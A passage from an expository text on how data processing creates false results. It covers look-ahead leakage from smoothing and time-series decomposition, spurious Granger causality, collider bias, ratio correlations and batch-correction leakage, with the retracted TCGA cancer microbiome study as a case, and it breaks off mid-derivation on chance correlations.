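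The model gains an advantage even without the raw values. The correlation between s(t) and x(t + 1) is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so s(t) alone explains a third of the variance of a number that nobody could predict. Together, s(t) and s(t − 1) explain 60%.

If the analyst smooths the whole series before splitting it, training on early data and testing on later data does not reveal this leakage, because the same equation holds in both the training and test rows. The model fails only in live use, because s(t) cannot be computed until x(t + 1) has arrived. A one-sided average of x(t), x(t − 1) and x(t − 2) uses no future values, so a model that relies on it cannot forecast the noise.

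*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such features in simulated stock trading. The US data covered 439 stocks, with a separate test for each year from 2016 to 2024. After each day's close, a model ranked the stocks, and the simulated portfolio bought the top tenth at the next morning's opening price. The researchers measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the variability of returns. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and a five-day forecast horizon, the ratio was a modest 0.68. When the researchers let the rolling features reach three days into the future and changed nothing else, the ratio rose by 19.43, to a level implausible in real trading, even though the training data still came before the test data.

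Two comparisons support this explanation. A strategy that ranked stocks by their past 20-day return, without the altered features, gained nothing. When the researchers changed data from after the decision date, the rankings based on the leaky features changed, but those based on the clean features did not.

Not every use of future data does this much damage. When Zhang and colleagues normalised the features with averages from the whole sample instead of the training period, the Sharpe ratio for ridge regression stayed the same to two decimal places. A single future day has a large weight in a short rolling window but almost none in a fifteen-year average. Whether a feature includes data from the period being predicted matters more than how far ahead it looks. Using a full day's data to buy at that morning's opening price, a look-ahead of a few hours, added 21.65 to the ratio.

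### Scoring against a smoothed target

Smoothing the value to be predicted causes a different error. Suppose a model must forecast tomorrow's ten-day average, which covers tomorrow and the nine days up to today. Nine of the ten numbers are already known. If the numbers are pure noise, the best forecast explains 90% of the variance of the average and repeating today's average explains 80%, even though neither forecast contains any information about tomorrow's number.

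The high score comes from the overlap between neighbouring averages, the source of the Slutsky–Yule effect. This is not leakage, because the model uses only past data and would score just as well in live use. The score is misleading only if the user needs something other than the average. A planner who orders fuel for a rolling ten-day period may find the forecast useful, but a trader who profits from tomorrow's price change would learn nothing from it.

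Comparing a model with a simple forecast exposes the problem. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends the naïve forecast, which repeats the last known value, as one benchmark. It also warns against judging forecasts from plots. A forecast that trails the data by one step looks accurate because viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. In the ten-day example, a model that explains 85% of the variance beats the naïve forecast but is less accurate than adding up the nine known numbers.

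The two errors can occur together when an analyst smooths a whole series with a two-sided smoother and takes both the inputs and the target from the smoothed series. With the three-term average, the input s(t) and the target s(t + 1) share x(t) and x(t + 1), and x(t + 1) is not yet known at the time of the forecast.

### Decomposing a whole series at once

Forecasters of electricity demand, wind and rainfall often split a time series into components that add up to the original. Some components move slowly and others quickly, and each is more regular than the original. Forecasters then predict each component separately and add the predictions, or give all the components to one model.

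*Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (Safari, Price and Chung, 2020) describes empirical mode decomposition, a popular method for splitting a time series into components. The algorithm draws a smooth curve through the peaks of the series and another through the troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves. It repeats this until the average is close to zero, and the remaining fast oscillation is the first component. It then subtracts that component from the original series and repeats the process on the rest, which yields progressively slower components.

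Every stage uses future values. A point is a peak only if the next value is lower, and the curve between two peaks depends on both of them. Wavelet methods, which use filters to separate waves of different lengths, can also use future values. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (Nikseresht, 2026) proves that the filters in one of these methods, the empirical wavelet transform, are symmetric. A future value has the same weight as the value equally far in the past, and some of these weights are not zero. Each component is therefore the output of a two-sided filter, which uses both past and future values.

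Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, decomposed India's summer monsoon rainfall from 1871 to 1901, then repeated the decomposition after adding 1902 and again after adding 1903. Each added year changed the component values for earlier years, even though the rainfall in those years had not changed. If a forecaster decomposes a century of rainfall and then sets aside the last decade for testing, the training values already depend on that decade, and the component values for each test year depend on the years after it.

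*Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that most of the hybrid models in its literature review decompose the whole series before splitting it into training and test parts. Some forecasters split first and then decompose each part separately. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VMDNet* that this still leaks future information, because each component value in the test part depends on later test values.

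Walk-forward decomposition avoids the problem. Gao, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, describe the procedure:

1. To forecast x(t), take only the latest w known values, from x(t − w) to x(t − 1).
2. Decompose this window by itself.
3. Give the model the last few points of each component.
4. Move the window forward one step and decompose again.

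A variant gives the model every point in the window. Nikseresht sets the boundaries between wavelengths once, using the training data, because otherwise "component 3" could refer to different waves in different windows. He also takes the scaling from the training period and fills in values between monthly figures using only past observations.

### What accuracy remains without the leak

Safari and colleagues compared the two procedures on hourly electricity demand in Saskatchewan, Canada, and on the output of a wind farm there. They forecast one hour ahead with two standard methods, an extreme learning machine (a neural network with random hidden weights) and a support vector machine. The demand errors in the table are average percentages, and the wind errors are root-mean-square errors.

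| Forecast | Whole series decomposed once | Decomposed again at each step | No decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, extreme learning machine | 0.58% | 3.21% | 1.18% |
| Demand, support vector machine | 0.68% | 2.77% | 1.12% |
| Wind, extreme learning machine | 0.88 | 3.18 | 2.25 |
| Wind, support vector machine | 0.93 | 3.24 | 2.18 |

Under realistic conditions, decomposition increased the error in all four comparisons and more than doubled it for demand. Comparing only one-time decomposition with no decomposition would misleadingly suggest that decomposition cuts the error by 40% to 60%.

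The main cause is distortion at the end of the series. Without the next value, the algorithm cannot identify the latest peak or trough, so it extrapolates, and the components become inaccurate where the forecast starts. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, however. The models first trained on a period that the researchers had decomposed in one piece, so most training components were free of this distortion, but the test components were not. A model trained on walk-forward components could have learned to compensate for it.

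Feng and colleagues avoided this mismatch by decomposing every input window separately, in both training and testing. They forecast Polish electricity demand for the next two weeks from the previous two. Their full model had a mean squared error of 0.231, and using the raw data instead raised it by 7.8%, to 0.249. The benefit depended on the network handling each component separately. When it merged the components before forecasting, the error was 0.274, worse than with no decomposition.

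*Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports gains of similar size. A fixed wavelet reduced the error of PatchTST, an established forecasting network, by 1.5% to 7.8% on eight of nine datasets, though with only one random seed. Decomposition can be worth using, but an improvement of half or more, like the one from one-time decomposition in Saskatchewan, is a reason to look for a leak.

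Some walk-forward results also need checking. Niyogi repeated the decomposition for each year, using data only up to that year, and kept only the final value of each component, so later data could not change it. His network then explained 86% of the variance of monsoon rainfall in the test period and 95% in further forecasts. Yet the series has only 152 yearly totals and almost no autocorrelation. The component values kept for a year also add up to that year's rainfall, so the network must forecast each year using only values from earlier years. Nonlinear patterns can exist without autocorrelation, but running the method on the same totals in shuffled order would be a useful check for leaks. A method without a leak should explain none of the variance in the shuffled series.

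### Granger causality

The same movement of information through time can create false causes, because Granger causality, a common statistical test of influence, compares forecasts. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves the forecast of Y. The economist Clive Granger introduced the idea in the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to economies, climates and brains.

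The usual measure of its strength, which Barnett and Seth (2015), in *Granger causality for state space models*, take from John Geweke, is

F(X → Y) = ln(V₁/V₂).

V₁ is the variance of the forecast error when the forecast uses only Y's past, and V₂ is the variance when it also uses X's past. If X's past does not help, the variances are equal and F is 0. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

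F measures improvement in prediction, not the effect of changing X. Granger's definition required a forecast from all other information in the universe, so that only improvement unique to X would count. Analysts often use just the two series, and a third series that drives both can then make F positive. Processing can also make F positive when it was exactly 0 for the original series.

### How a delay creates an influence

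Suppose the weather affects two shops in the same way each day. Let a(t) and b(t) be each shop's sales on day t minus its average, both with a variance of 1. Their correlation on the same day is 0.8, and different days are independent. Yesterday's sales at either shop don't help predict today's sales at the other, so F is 0 in both directions.

Now suppose the accounting software records the second shop's sales under the next day's date. The recorded series is b′(t) = b(t − 1). Its own past is still useless for predicting it, so V₁ = 1. But a(t − 1) has a correlation of 0.8 with b(t − 1), and using it reduces the error variance to V₂ = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The result is

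F(a → b′) = ln(1/0.36) ≈ 1.02.

F is still 0 in the opposite direction. The first shop therefore appears to have a strong, one-way influence on the second, but this apparent influence comes entirely from the date column. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (Solo, 2015) gives the general form of this example.

Centred smoothing creates the reverse error. If we smooth b with the three-term average and leave a unchanged, yesterday's smoothed value already contains b(t), today's sales at the second shop, mixed with two earlier values. A model with a long enough history of smoothed values can separate b(t) from the earlier values almost completely, so F from the smoothed series to a approaches the same 1.02, and the second shop appears to influence the first.

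### Which filters leave the measure unchanged

Solo's theorem covers one-sided filters that are stable, meaning that the effect of any input dies away. When the analyst applies such filters to each series separately, F is unchanged if both filters are minimum phase. A filter is minimum phase if another stable, one-sided filter can reverse it, recovering the present raw value from the present and past filtered values.

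Exponential smoothing, for instance, sets y(t) = αx(t) + (1 − α)y(t − 1), with α between 0 and 1. The analyst can recover the raw value as x(t) = [y(t) − (1 − α)y(t − 1)]/α, so the filter is minimum phase. A one-step delay is not minimum phase, because recovering today's raw value requires tomorrow's filtered value. The condition makes sense because F compares the information in two pasts, and if the filtered past contains the same information as the raw past, every forecast is as good as before.

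The one exception is that F also stays the same if both series go through the same all-pass filter, which shifts waves in time without changing their heights, as long as any further filtering is minimum phase. For example, delaying both shops' records by a day leaves F unchanged. In every other case, filtering changes F. A moving average with equal weights narrowly fails the minimum-phase condition because it erases some wavelengths completely and no stable filter can restore them.

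Barnett and Seth stated in 2011 that any stable one-sided filter leaves F unchanged. They corrected this in 2015, after Solo pointed out that the filter must also be minimum phase. The condition matters in brain imaging, where scanners record blood flow, which responds to nerve activity with a delay of seconds. Solo found that a standard model of this response in the motor cortex is not minimum phase. The exception for shared filters does not apply, because the timing of the response varies from one part of the brain to another. As a result, a region whose blood flow responds early can appear to drive one whose blood flow responds late.

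The theorem assumes unlimited data. With finite data, even a harmless filter makes the test less reliable, because the forecasting model needs more past values to undo the filtering. Barnett and Seth simulated series with up to ten rounds of minimum-phase smoothing. Ordinary autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of past ones, had less power to detect a real influence and more bias than state-space models, which can represent the smoothing directly.

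Keeping only every tenth value of two time series, or every third month, can also make one appear to influence the other when it doesn't. Solo proved that this thinning doesn't create a false influence if the random shocks to the two series are uncorrelated. If the shocks are correlated, a one-way influence generally turns into an apparent two-way influence.

### Measurement noise

Noise in the recordings can create a false influence without any filtering. Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, studied two series in which Y drives X and X has no effect on Y:

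X(t) = aX(t − 1) + bY(t − 1) + shock,

Y(t) = dY(t − 1) + shock.

If the recording of Y is noisy, its recorded past only imperfectly reflects its true past. The past of X contains traces of the true Y, so it improves the forecast of Y, and X appears to influence Y. The false influence grows with the noise and with d, the strength of Y's memory. Noise in the recording of X alone cannot create a false influence, but it can hide the real one.

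In their simulation, a was 0.4, b was 0.6 and d was 0.9. The noise on Y had a standard deviation of 2.5, slightly more than the variation in Y itself, and the noise on X was small. The analysis then reversed the true direction of influence, so that X appeared to drive Y but Y did not appear to drive X.

Nalatore and colleagues reduced the problem with an algorithm that estimates the noise and the dynamics together, then reconstructs the clean series. In their simulations, a Granger test on the reconstructed series recovered the correct direction of influence and worked better than reading the influence from the estimated dynamics. However, the reconstruction is a two-sided smoother, so each value draws on later observations as well as earlier ones. Where the assumed model may be wrong, using the estimated dynamics would be safer because it keeps smoothed values out of the forecasting test.

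### The time-reversal check

One check for false influence is to run the series backwards. If X drives Y, the apparent influence of X should weaken or change direction when time is reversed. In *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) accept that X drives Y only if the net influence, F(X → Y) − F(Y → X), is lower in the reversed data.

The time-reversal check works well against one common source of error, which is that electrodes on the scalp each pick up a mixture of the same brain signals and interference. If the sources are independent, the covariance between electrode 1 now and electrode 2 five steps later equals the covariance between electrode 1 now and electrode 2 five steps earlier. Reversing time therefore leaves the covariances and the net influence unchanged, so the check rejects the influence. In simulations with 2,000 time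 points, the ordinary test often reported influence between such mixtures, while the time-reversal check rarely did.

Winkler and colleagues also proved that the check gives the right answer when a real influence runs in only one direction, provided the relationship is linear, the shocks to the two series are uncorrelated and there is no measurement noise. The check does not detect a hidden common cause. In their simulations, it still gave false positives when a third series drove both of the others.

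A delay also passes the time-reversal check. In the shop example, reversing time makes b′ lead a, so the influence of 1.02 changes direction, just as a real one would. The delayed series satisfies b′(t) = 0.8a(t − 1) + e(t), where e is independent noise with a variance of 0.36. If one shop's sales really did respond to the other's a day later, they could follow exactly the same equation. No statistical test on these two columns can tell the two cases apart, so the analyst has to find out how the dates were assigned.

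### How deleting rows creates a false cause

The last kind of error does not involve time. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines and two possible faults, A and B. Each fault occurs with probability 0.1, independently of the other. An alarm sounds if a machine has either fault. To study faults, an analyst keeps only the rows with an alarm.

| Machines | All rows | Rows with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
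| Both faults | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 90 | 90 |
| Only B | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 810 | 0 |

In the full table, fault B occurs in 10 of the 100 machines with fault A and in 90 of the 900 without it, a probability of 0.1 in both groups. In the filtered table, the probability of B is still 0.1 for machines with fault A, but 1 for machines without it. Filtering changes the correlation between the faults from 0 to −0.9. Each fault now seems to protect against the other, and someone who believed this might leave fault A unrepaired.

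Either of the two faults can set off the alarm, so among machines with an alarm, if fault A is absent, fault B must be present. Selecting rows by a common effect of two variables can link them even when neither influences the other and they have no common cause. Statisticians call this collider bias. Because the filtering creates the link, a model that predicts B from the absence of A will pass a test on filtered machines and fail on unfiltered ones.

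An analyst can also filter data unintentionally. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who show signs of either of two diseases, most other patients will have no test result. Deleting the incomplete rows then selects patients by whether they were tested, which is a common effect of the two diseases, much as the alarm selects machines.

A less extreme filter produces a weaker link. The odds ratio, the number of machines with both faults times the number with neither, divided by the number with only A times the number with only B, measures its strength. It is 1 when the faults are independent. Deleting rows multiplies it by

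k(both) × k(neither) / [k(only A) × k(only B)],

where each k is the share of rows of that kind that the analyst keeps. The alarm keeps every faulty machine and no healthy ones, so the odds ratio falls to 0. If the alarm also sounds by mistake on 20% of healthy machines, the odds ratio is 0.2, and the probability of fault B is 0.36 without fault A and 0.1 with it.

Deletion creates no false link when this factor equals 1. This happens if rows disappear at random, if deletion depends on only one of the two variables, or if each variable has a separate chance of causing a deletion. For example, suppose a temperature sensor fails more often in hot weather and a vibration sensor fails more often under strong vibration. If the two sensors fail independently, deleting every row with a missing value creates no link between temperature and vibration.

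For a model that predicts a label, deleting examples based only on the model's inputs does not change the probability of the label given those inputs, although it leaves fewer examples to learn from in some regions. That probability does change if deletion depends on the label. If an analyst discards 90% of the machines without fault A to balance the table, the share with fault A rises from 10% to 53%, and the model's predictions need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities. In the pump example, deleting the two days gives no reason to expect a false link, because the engineer did not choose them based on their readings.

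Analysts often do not know why values are missing. They can compare the deleted rows with the remaining ones on the complete columns. A difference suggests that the rows were not deleted at random, but a match is weaker evidence that they were, because deletion may still depend on the unrecorded values.

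## How normalisation and batch correction can write the answer into the data

Dividing two unrelated columns by a third can make them correlated, just as deleting rows can. Analysts do this whenever they turn raw figures into rates, percentages or amounts per person.

### Dividing by a shared quantity

Karl Pearson described the problem in 1897, and his formula for the three bones follows from a short approximation. Let x, y and z be independent positive quantities, and write each one as its average times one plus a relative deviation: x = x̄(1 + a), y = ȳ(1 + b) and z = z̄(1 + c). If the deviations are small,

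x/z ≈ (x̄/z̄)(1 + a − c) and y/z ≈ (ȳ/z̄)(1 + b − c).

Constants do not affect a correlation, so the two ratios correlate as strongly as a − c and b − c do. Since a, b and c are independent, the covariance of these differences is the variance of c. If x, y and z all have the same relative variance v², the covariance is v² and each difference has a variance of 2v², so the correlation is v²/(2v²) = 0.5. Both ratios are small when z is large, and this alone makes them rise and fall together. The correlation rises to 0.8 if z has twice the relative standard deviation of x and y, and falls to 0.2 if it has half.

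Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, includes an exercise with Pearson's skull measurements. The standard deviations were 3.89% of the mean for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. Dividing breadth and height by length produces a correlation of about 0.43 between the two ratios, even if the breadth, height and length come from three different skulls chosen at random.

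The correlation between the ratios will recur in new data, but it does not show that breadth and height are related. When the ratio itself is of interest, as with a drug dose per kilogram of body weight, division is the right choice.

A related problem arises when the divisor is a total that includes the numerators. Biologists who sequence the microbes in a sample usually convert the counts to shares, because the total number of sequences depends on the machine as well as the sample. If one sample has 100 sequences from microbe A, 100 from B and 800 from C, and another has 100, 100 and 200, the shares of A and B both rise from 10% to 25%. They seem to increase together, although neither count has changed. The ratio of A to B is 1 in both samples, which is why specialists in such data prefer to work with ratios between the parts.

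Converting values to shares of a total can also create negative correlations. The shares add up to 1, so the variance of their sum is zero. If p shares all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation must be −1/(p − 1), which is −0.5 for three shares and close to zero for a thousand.

### Batch correction

Batch correction adjusts samples according to where, when or on which machine they were measured, whereas division treats every sample alike. Its simplest form subtracts each batch's average from the values in that batch. If one hospital's machine reads four units too high, this removes the error, provided the hospitals have similar patients.

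Now suppose that 90% of the patients at hospital A are ill and 10% of those at hospital B, with 100 patients at each. The illness raises a blood marker by 10 units, and both hospitals' machines give the same reading for the same sample. The hospital averages still differ by 8 units because hospital A has more ill patients. Subtracting each hospital's average from its patients' readings removes this difference, but it also shrinks the gap between the average ill patient and the average healthy patient from 10 units to 3.6. In general, if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients and a share q is ill at one and 1 − q at the other, the fraction of the gap that remains is 4q(1 − q).

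To avoid removing the real difference between ill and healthy patients, analysts often give the correction software the diagnoses. The software then estimates the effects of hospital and illness together and subtracts only the hospital's part. But this can create a false difference between the ill and the healthy. If 98 of 100 patients at A are ill and 2 of 100 at B, the software has to separate the two effects using only the two healthy patients at A and the two ill ones at B. Any error in the estimated hospital effect shifts all the patients at a hospital by the same amount, and since nearly all of them have the same diagnosis, it also separates the ill from the healthy.

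The table shows both effects. The last column assumes a marker unrelated to the illness, identical machines, and an ordinary test comparing the 100 ill patients with the 100 healthy ones after correction.

| Ill at hospital A / B | Real difference left if the software lacks the diagnoses | False alarms in a nominal 5% test if it has them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 75% / 25% | 75% | 9% |
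| 90% / 10% | 36% | 24% |
| 98% / 2% | 8% | 58% |

If every patient at hospital A is ill and every patient at hospital B is healthy, no calculation can separate the effects of the hospital from those of the illness. With hundreds of markers, a classifier can also combine many small errors to identify the hospital reliably, and therefore the diagnosis. An ordinary test set does not reveal this if the analyst corrected all the data before splitting them.

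*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post, demonstrates the effect on simulated counts of 500 species in 200 samples. The samples came from four batches and contained no disease signal. The author invented disease labels and supplied them to the correction method supervised normalisation of microarrays (SNM). The corrected samples formed groups that matched the invented disease when the labels depended on the batches, but showed no obvious false pattern when the labels were independent of them.

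### Measuring the damage with known labels

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues tested ComBat, a popular method that estimates a shift and a scale for every feature at each site. In one experiment, they predicted healthy people's ages from brain scans in four collections, choosing people so that each collection covered a different age range, from 19–26 in the youngest to 61–79 in the oldest. In another, they predicted whether patients would survive sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data in which nearly all the patients at each hospital had the same outcome. They then repeated both experiments with a similar mix of ages or outcomes at every site.

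| Correction | Age error in years, sites differ | Age error, sites alike | Sepsis AUC, sites differ | Sepsis AUC, sites alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Fitted to all data, with labels | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fitted to training data, applied using test labels | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fitted to training data, without labels | 15.9 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

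When the sites differed, withholding the labels from the correction destroyed the signal, and the age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Supplying the labels appeared to improve the model, but this is leakage, because correcting a new person's scan would require knowing the age that the model is supposed to predict. Splitting the data before fitting the correction did not prevent the leakage if applying the correction still used the test labels. When the sites were alike, none of the corrections was clearly better than leaving the data uncorrected.

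Nieto and colleagues designed PrettYharmonize to avoid the leak. It corrects each test case several times, using a different label each time as if it were the true one, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. The method needs no test labels, but its good results may still come from differences between the sites. The spread of ages within each collection suggests that guessing the collection's average age, without using the scans, would give an error of only about 3.5 years, which is lower than that of every method in the table. PrettYharmonize also lost its advantage when the sites were alike. On simulated data with site effects and no real signal, it reduced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, where chance is 50%.

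A safer way to measure differences between machines is to scan the same volunteers, or the same test object, at every site. This doesn't use the labels, although Nieto and colleagues note that it is costly and that machines drift over time. The blog post points out that in studies of gene activity, statisticians usually leave the data uncorrected and include the batch as a variable in the final model. This can't separate a batch from a label that coincides with it either, but the uncertainty then appears in the results.

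### A microbial signature for almost every cancer

The best-known dispute over batch correction concerns *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, a 2020 study in *Nature*. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbes in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of genetic sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood across 33 types of cancer. They took the reads (short stretches of sequenced genetic material) that did not match the human genome, compared them with a database of microbes, and trained classifiers on the counts for each genus, a group of related species.

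The classifiers could tell most cancers apart, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. The researchers also reported that they could distinguish 100 cancer patients from 69 healthy people by the microbial material in their blood plasma. To address concerns about contamination, they repeated the analysis after discarding up to 92.3% of the sequence data. According to a press release from UC San Diego, the results held up, and the team could still detect many types of cancer from blood samples after removing the advanced cases. The study was central to the founding of Micronoma, a diagnostics company.

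Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on microbes from places such as the ocean floor. One of the two errors they found was that most of the supposed microbial reads were human. The initial filtering had left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers they checked. The microbe database lacked the human genome but contained unfinished microbial genomes, some with stray human DNA, so human reads could match only the microbes. Bladder cancer samples averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads in the original data and 36 in the new analysis.

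The other error was in the normalisation, which was meant to remove differences between sequencing centres. It helps explain why the classifiers were so accurate, which misidentified human reads alone do not, since every sample contains human DNA. The most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp. None of the 79 tumours of this type had any reads from the virus, and only one sample in the entire archive did, with two reads. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low or lower. A single cut-off therefore picked out 90% of these tumours and fewer than 1% of all other samples.

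Other viruses showed the same pattern. All 906 head and neck samples had zero reads from *Mulikevirus*, but normalisation gave the healthy tissue lower values than almost all the tumours.

### Classifying a table of zeros

Individual viruses might have been exceptions, so Gihawi and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. They kept only genera that appeared in fewer than 50 samples, then removed every sample that contained any of these genera. The raw counts that remained were all zero. No classifier can learn from such a table, because all the rows are identical.

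Next, Gihawi and colleagues replaced each zero with the value that the original study's normalisation had given it. The strictest version of the normalised data included 66 of the genera, and the archive supplied 12,803 tumours. Using the original study's code, they trained one classifier for each of 32 cancer types to separate that type from all the others. The median sensitivity (the share of tumours of the chosen type that a classifier correctly identifies) was 0.94, and the median specificity (the share of other tumours that it correctly excludes) was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the area under the classifier's sensitivity–specificity curve was at least as large as the original classifier's.

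This was a null run, meaning a run of the pipeline on data known to contain no signal. It is stronger evidence than the implausible microbes, because those could be real microbes that were mislabelled. A table of zeros contains no microbes, so everything the classifiers learned from it must have come from the processing. The experiment shows that the study's high accuracy was no evidence of real signal, though the non-zero counts could still have contained some.

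### How a zero can come to mark a cancer

The normalisation had two stages, a transformation called voom followed by SNM. Voom converts each count to a logarithm of counts per million:

log₂[(count + 0.5) / (total reads + 1) × 1,000,000].

The formula adds 0.5 to the count because zero has no logarithm, so the value for a missing microbe depends on the sample's total number of reads. A zero becomes log₂(0.5), or −1, in a sample with one million reads, and log₂(0.125), or −3, in a sample with four million. If one cancer's samples typically have one million reads and another's have four million, a cut-off of −2 on the value for a virus absent from both separates the two cancers.

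Correcting for the sequencing centre does not necessarily remove this difference. If one centre handled equal numbers of both cancers, its average value would be −2. Subtracting that average would turn the two values into +1 and −1, which are just as easy to tell apart.

This is only one possible explanation. Different samples rarely have the same number of reads, so the formula alone is unlikely to give 71 tumours an identical value, and some other step must have contributed. Gihawi and colleagues suggested that information may have leaked in during the supervised stage, but said they did not know exactly where the original code went wrong. A reader commenting on a Retraction Watch report (2024) proposed that the researchers had mistakenly kept 58 uninformative genera, including *Hepandensovirus*, which their own code had marked for removal before voom. The reader linked to code for checking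 this, but a comment on a news site is weak evidence.

### Did the software know the cancer type?

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the normalisation had never used the cancer types. It was set to preserve differences between sample types, such as tumour, healthy tissue or blood. In an update to the blog post on supervised normalisation, its author accepted this correction and agreed that it made a bias towards particular cancers less likely, but added that sample type was itself strongly correlated with the hospital.

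Batch correction can add information about cancer type to the data even when the software isn't given the cancer types. Correcting for hospital or sequencing centre shifts all the samples from one place together, so if a place supplied only one type of cancer, any error in its shift marks that type. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, report that the data for ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from a centre at the University of North Carolina. Sepich-Poore and colleagues conceded that the cancer types were unevenly distributed across centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced cancer information indirectly, but they considered the practical effect minimal.

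Their main evidence came from training classifiers on the raw counts and on the normalised values within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets of classifiers had similar accuracy and significant overlap in the microbes they used. If the signal came only from normalisation, the classifiers trained on raw counts should have been much less accurate. This is good evidence that the raw data contain something that differs between cancers. It does not show that the difference is microbial or comes from the cancer, because samples at one centre still come from different hospitals and parts of the body. The comparison also does not account for the table of zeros, where the raw data contain nothing to learn.

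Sepich-Poore and colleagues also disputed the other error. They found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and the classifiers performed about as well without the affected genera. They attributed the fall in microbial reads mainly to the use of a more complete human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020. When they reprocessed the archive with stricter filters, classifiers still distinguished 24 types of cancer, with average AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 for pairs of types.

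The blog post reached a different result after its author removed more from the data, first subtracting background microbes using healthy tissue from the same part of the body, then correcting for the hospital. On 1,809 tumours of 16 types, a classifier was right 6% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common type. But these steps could also have erased a real signal. Bacteria linked to a cancer may also live in the healthy tissue beside it, and where hospital and cancer type nearly coincide, removing the effect of one removes most of the effect of the other, as it did with the blood marker. The author therefore said that the result did not rule out a real association.

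### The retractions and what remains

*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. The notice said that expert reviewers had examined the criticisms and the replies, and that the affected conclusions "are no longer supported".

More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. One of them, published in 2022, predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the normalised values. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted it (*Retraction Note*, 2025) after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce their results. An error in one shared dataset can produce several papers that seem to support one another.

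Researchers still disagree about how much of the signal is real. In *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) compared two newer sets of microbial profiles from the archive, one by the original team and one by a group that included some of the critics. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on which set they started from, a cancer's profile in one set was closer to its profile in the other than to those of other cancers. They concluded that the signatures are biological and not processing artefacts.

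The agreement makes it unlikely that either team's software created the signatures, but both sets of profiles come from largely the same samples, so contamination from a particular hospital or laboratory would appear in both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for batch effects, because there were too few samples of each cancer.

Their more specific checks gave mixed results. Both sets were highly accurate against clinical tests for human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical and throat cancers, but performed poorly for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and for hepatitis B. Twelve microbes in one set and 60 in the other were linked to overall survival, but only four of these links appeared in both sets, and randomly shuffled data produced about as many links as the real data.

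Zhu and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that after strict removal of human reads, the microbial signal in the archive's tumours is often indistinguishable from noise or contamination. They accept papillomavirus in cervical cancer, *H. pylori* in stomach cancer and *Fusobacterium* in bowel cancer, which other kinds of evidence also support. For *H. pylori*, they cite a separate study of 27 stomach biopsies in which sequencing agreed closely with a direct chemical test for the bacterium's DNA, so the poor detection that Ma and colleagues found may be specific to the archive. For any new claim, Zhu and colleagues want researchers to rule out contamination with blank control samples, find the microbe in the tissue itself, grow it in culture and show in experiments that it affects the tumour.

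## Why many inputs guarantee strong correlations by chance

In the tumour data, about as many microbes appeared to predict survival after random shuffling as before it, so better processing would not have removed every false pattern. When many unrelated columns are compared with a label, the strength of the best chance match depends mainly on the number of examples, n, and the number of inputs, p.

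### One unrelated input

A label and an input measured on n examples form two columns of n values. If we subtract each column's average and rescale the column so that its squared values add up to 1, each column becomes an arrow of length 1, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Subtracting the average removes one dimension, so the arrows lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the label and input are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, one arrow points in a random direction relative to the other.

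Dividing n − 1 independent bell-curve numbers g₁, g₂ and so on by the square root of their summed squares gives such a random direction. If the first coordinate runs along the other arrow, then

r² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ₋₁²).

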